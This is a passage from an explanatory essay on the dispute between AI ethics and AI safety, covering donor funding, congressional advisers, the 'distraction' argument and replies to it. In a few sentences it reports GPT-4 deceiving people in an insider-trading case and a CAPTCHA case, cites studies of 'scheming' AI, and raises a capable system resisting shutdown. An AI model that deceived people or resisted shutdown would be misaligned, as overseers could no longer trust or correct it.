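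The opposite political side also complains about the same donors. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, describes his argument. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a few foundations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

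Sacks agrees with Ahmed that the donors spend heavily, but they infer opposite effects. Sacks thinks talk of doom has made Americans suspicious of AI in general, which should help anyone who wants rules on hiring software or face recognition. Ahmed thinks it leaves less room for those rules. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't give much support to either view.

### Congress and the 2026 elections

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the best-documented account of donors' access to lawmakers. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology advisers in government. By the autumn of 2023 more than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Like Martin Heinrich,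 Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young were leading on AI legislation and had donor-funded advisers. Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has little patience for technology and may act once and then stop paying attention. If he is right, time really is scarce, and shaping the first law matters more because there may not be a second. Deborah Raji complained that fear of extinction was pushing senators towards licences for advanced AI, which would protect the biggest companies.

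Horizon replied that it does not select fellows for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. The fellows' work varied. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on semiconductor legislation, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

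None of this shows what the same offices would have done otherwise. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress was badly short of staff who understood technology, so without Horizon a job might have gone unfilled, or the senator might have relied more on company lobbyists. Civil rights groups also had some access to Congress. That September the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about harms from existing systems, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji argued that such groups had far less money and coordination, which is a fair complaint about how much influence they had.

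*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties in the November 2026 midterm elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are all present or near-term harms, and they were prominent enough for politicians to think they would win votes. If existential risk had driven present harms off the political agenda, the effect should have been visible by then, after three more years of warnings and a steep rise in funding.

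But this evidence is about campaigns, and a topic can do well in campaign speeches without getting committee time. Those three issues are also not the ones Ahmed usually raises. Electricity bills and children's safety worry many voters, while wrongful arrests after a bad face-recognition match affect a small number of people, many of them Black. Racial discrimination could be getting less attention in Congress even while "present harms" as a whole get more, and concern about electricity prices could be displacing it as easily as concern about extinction. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggested another way this could happen. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the debate, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when civil rights need more attention.

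The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda of the Congress that begins in January 2027, and it expects hearings and subpoenas on the subject. Committees publish their hearing topics and witness lists, so researchers could measure how much time goes to discrimination, jobs, children and catastrophe, and compare that with the years before ChatGPT.

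## How AI safety researchers have answered

Hardly anyone in AI safety has answered Ahmed's study directly. A link to it on one of the community's main web forums received three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and could not tell what the main point was. The person who posted the link explained that the paper was not theirs, and the last comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed whether the study described the community accurately.

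The closest thing to a fuller reply is Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Häggström, a mathematician who now works mostly on AI safety, criticises Gebru and Torres's paper from the same special issue as Ahmed's but does not mention Ahmed's paper. Other people in and around AI safety have answered the general charge that existential risk distracts from present harms. They were mostly replying to other critics, but Ahmed's argument is similar enough that their answers are relevant to it.

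### A shared cause

In the 2023 article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that they and the extreme risks both stem from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the extreme risks were getting too little attention from others, partly because they seemed speculative. He compared this to the foundation's work on pandemics, which also looked theoretical until the coronavirus arrived.

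Some of Ahmed's examples do share a root with catastrophic risks, in that the system fails to do what its makers want. Nobody who builds a face-recognition system wants it to pick out the wrong person, and research into why models fail could help prevent that. But a surveillance system that accurately follows protesters does what its makers and buyers want, and hiring software that favours graduates of elite universities may be doing what the employer asked for. Making such systems follow instructions more reliably would not help. Nor would it address one of the catastrophic risks, that someone uses a model to build a weapon, since a model that follows instructions is what that person wants.

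Levine's point about neglect was fair in 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritise existential risk from AI and its leaders saw little money or status in the subject. Funding has grown since then, which supports Ahmed's reply that the neglect is over. The field also has plenty of recruits. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

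A defender could reply that neglect depends on the size of the problem. The computing needed to train one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget would pay for only a few. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes work on present harms look even more neglected, because Humanity AI's much smaller annual budget might not pay for one. A donor who still prefers to fund safety would have to base the case on how large and likely the catastrophe is.

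### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Häggström points out that warnings about extinction could make more people care about the effects of AI in general. If enough of that interest spilled over to AI ethics, the field would gain from the warnings rather than be crowded out by them.

Erich Grunewald made the first serious attempt to check this in 2023. As Häggström summarises it, Grunewald looked at several rough measures of attention and resources after the burst of coverage that spring, and found that AI ethics had gained substantially over the rest of the year. The review covers only a few months, before most of the growth in safety budgets, and ChatGPT could have raised interest in everything to do with AI. Häggström also cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who were first told about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's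 later results, but both are evidence about individuals rather than budgets.

Swoboda and colleagues disputed the "distraction argument" in 2025. In their reconstruction, the argument's premises are that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. Its conclusion is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed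 bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

This is a good answer to the theory that companies invented the fear to avoid regulation, but a weaker one to Ahmed, whose complaint is partly about lawmakers' time. California's legislators had to consider the catastrophe bill before Newsom could veto it, and a bill that fails can take as many hours as one that passes. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Grunewald's review for the claim that attention to one risk can increase attention to others, so the two sources are not independent. Swoboda and colleagues do concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on removing toxic material from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think would achieve nothing.

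Häggström regards the empirical question as unanswered and thinks it matters more whether the risk is real. Some loss to other causes may be worth accepting if it is, but if the risk is a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker has called it, money spent on it is wasted even if none of that money would otherwise have gone to other causes.

Even agreement about the size of the risk would not settle everything, because Ahmed's case for disclosing who funds whom holds either way.

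Häggström also noticed that demands for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, while safety researchers rarely object to ethicists' work. Safety researchers may be acting out of courtesy, but they also have less reason to complain because their field has far more philanthropic money.

### Where a belief comes from

Ahmed, Gebru and Torres all look closely at where the fear of AI came from and who paid to spread it. One answer is that this history cannot show whether the fear is justified. Accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin, and not because of the evidence, is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not good evidence for the structure, but chemists tested the idea and it was right.

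Häggström makes this kind of objection to Gebru and Torres, though without using the term. He accuses them of "grievance archaeology" for spending many pages on links between AI safety and discredited ideas such as eugenics. He accepts that the history explains some things, such as why the heads of leading AI companies sign warnings about extinction and then race to build the technology. But even a complete history of the movement would not show whether a very capable system with the wrong goal would resist being shut down.

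Häggström then does something similar. He suggests that some ethicists see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble making sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He labels this as speculation and offers it only after arguing that the risk is real. Still, an explanation of why people doubt the risk is not evidence that they are wrong.

Ahmed's study mostly avoids the fallacy. She and her co-authors write that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, not that the claims are false. This is reasonable, because few senators or newspaper readers can check the technical arguments, and most have to decide whom to trust. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the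 majority will be right only 60% of the time, even though an outsider will see all 101 agree. Funding can also weaken the evidence from agreement. If donors mostly support people who already take extinction risk seriously, a poll of those people is poor evidence of how strong the case is.

### What the safety side concedes

Transformer accepts much of this criticism in an article that also discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder. The reporter describes a field in which funders and researchers often live, work and socialise in the same few places. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, grew out of an organisation whose founder had worked at OpenAI. The founder later took a senior safety post in the US government and is married to an adviser at Coefficient. People in the field told the reporter that they generally handle such conflicts in good faith.

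The closeness also affects the research. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to this field rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream academic venues. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. The group takes the risk seriously and wants better evidence for it.

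Ordinary peer review would not fix all this. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and some overworked reviewers hand the papers to ChatGPT. But outside criticism can take other forms. *Big Picture AI Safety* drew on interviews that asked people in the field what big mistakes the community had made. The interviewer told them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions, which at least reduces some of the repetition of each other's views.

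The magazine published such an article about its main funder's circle, which is some evidence that donors don't dictate what their grantees write. But it is only one article, and its remedy, more contact with outsiders, would require little of the donors. The reporter does not ask whether some of the donors' money would do more good elsewhere.

### Evidence since 2024

A community that makes forecasts can also earn trust by getting them right. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the ai people have been right a lot*, argues along these lines. One sceptical commenter replied that there is no clear evidence that the safety movement has changed the course of AI for the better. That is a separate question, since accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better outcomes. Ahmed suggested a clearer test on Overthink in April 2024, when she wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia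 within three to five years would say once that time had passed, which will be April 2027 at the earliest.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a large experiment relevant to biological weapons in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

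Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

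Ahmed argued that a chatbot makes little difference because an attacker still needs a laboratory and reagents. Hong and colleagues gave participants both, and nearly all of them still failed. Her conclusion therefore holds up for novices using mid-2025 models, with stronger support than she gave.

Newer models are more worrying. In July 2026 Anthropic chose to treat Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. In an earlier assessment, reposted as *claude fable 5*, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic expected the less capable Sonnet 5 to give only limited help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people with expertise.

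These are a company's judgments about its own products, and taking a precaution doesn't show how large the risk is. They are still compatible with the trial's results, because the trial tested novices and Anthropic is more concerned about people with money or training. Those people are also the most likely to have the laboratory and reagents that Ahmed mentioned, so her argument offers the least reassurance about them. A trial with trained biologists and current models would be far more informative than another argument about what is already on the internet.

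Some evidence on loss of control was already available in 2024. Häggström cites two much-discussed cases in which GPT-4 showed signs of being able to deceive people, one involving insider trading and the other a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots. Häggström calls both isolated and relatively harmless, and they are far less serious than extinction. But they involved an existing system, so researchers studying this kind of deception do not have to rely on thought experiments alone.

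### How broad the field is

Another answer is that critics mistake one part of AI safety for the whole. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs that make systems fail. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

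Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method accounts for some of this breadth. They searched for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. They also left out web forums, which Ahmed studied closely, and most preprints. The review and Ahmed's study can both be right about different groups that use the same name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Ahmed's study when they describe how narrow the discussion has become. They worry that the focus on existential risk has overshadowed decades of engineering, which is also a complaint about crowding out, but on behalf of different people.

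In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini say they think many safety researchers would accept the broad definition of their field but still treat bias and privacy as marginal. They want practice to match the definition, which means that researchers on bias would take part in political discussions of AI safety and every project would be judged on its merits.

That is more a call for reform than a defence of the current field. If someone tells Ahmed that AI safety has always included work on bias, she can fairly ask how much of the safety budget goes to that work.

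### A proposal to work on shared problems

In March 2026 the same two reviewers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, proposed a way to bring the fields together in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,770 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on safety. They think open hostility, silence and polite coexistence have all served both fields badly. They would rather researchers find and work together on problems that both sides care about, and be explicit about the disagreements that remain.

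Some AI safety researchers have found plenty of common ground with AI ethicists. Both fields study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different reasons. Ethicists tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Each field also has methods that the other lacks. Ethicists often involve affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. For instance, people rejected by hiring software could help decide what a safety test should look for.

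The language of safety papers has also moved closer to that of ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. The finer comparisons also need some caution, because one person classified all 3,550 papers from their titles and abstracts.

The proposal does not address most of Ahmed's complaints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside funding, lobbying, worldviews and the social differences between the communities, which they say need another kind of research. They cite Ahmed's study as part of that research and note that nobody has done the equivalent for AI ethics. They also ask whether some sources of funding encourage hostility, but leave the question open. An ethicist and a safety researcher could write a paper on benchmarks together while the same few foundations still decided which benchmarks to fund and which advisers to place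 in Congress.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that confrontation may sometimes work better than cooperation, for instance when a compromise would let companies look responsible without changing much. Confrontation could also work better for getting groups to disclose their funding. Groups that play down their links to effective altruism have little reason to reveal them just because they share a research problem with their critics.
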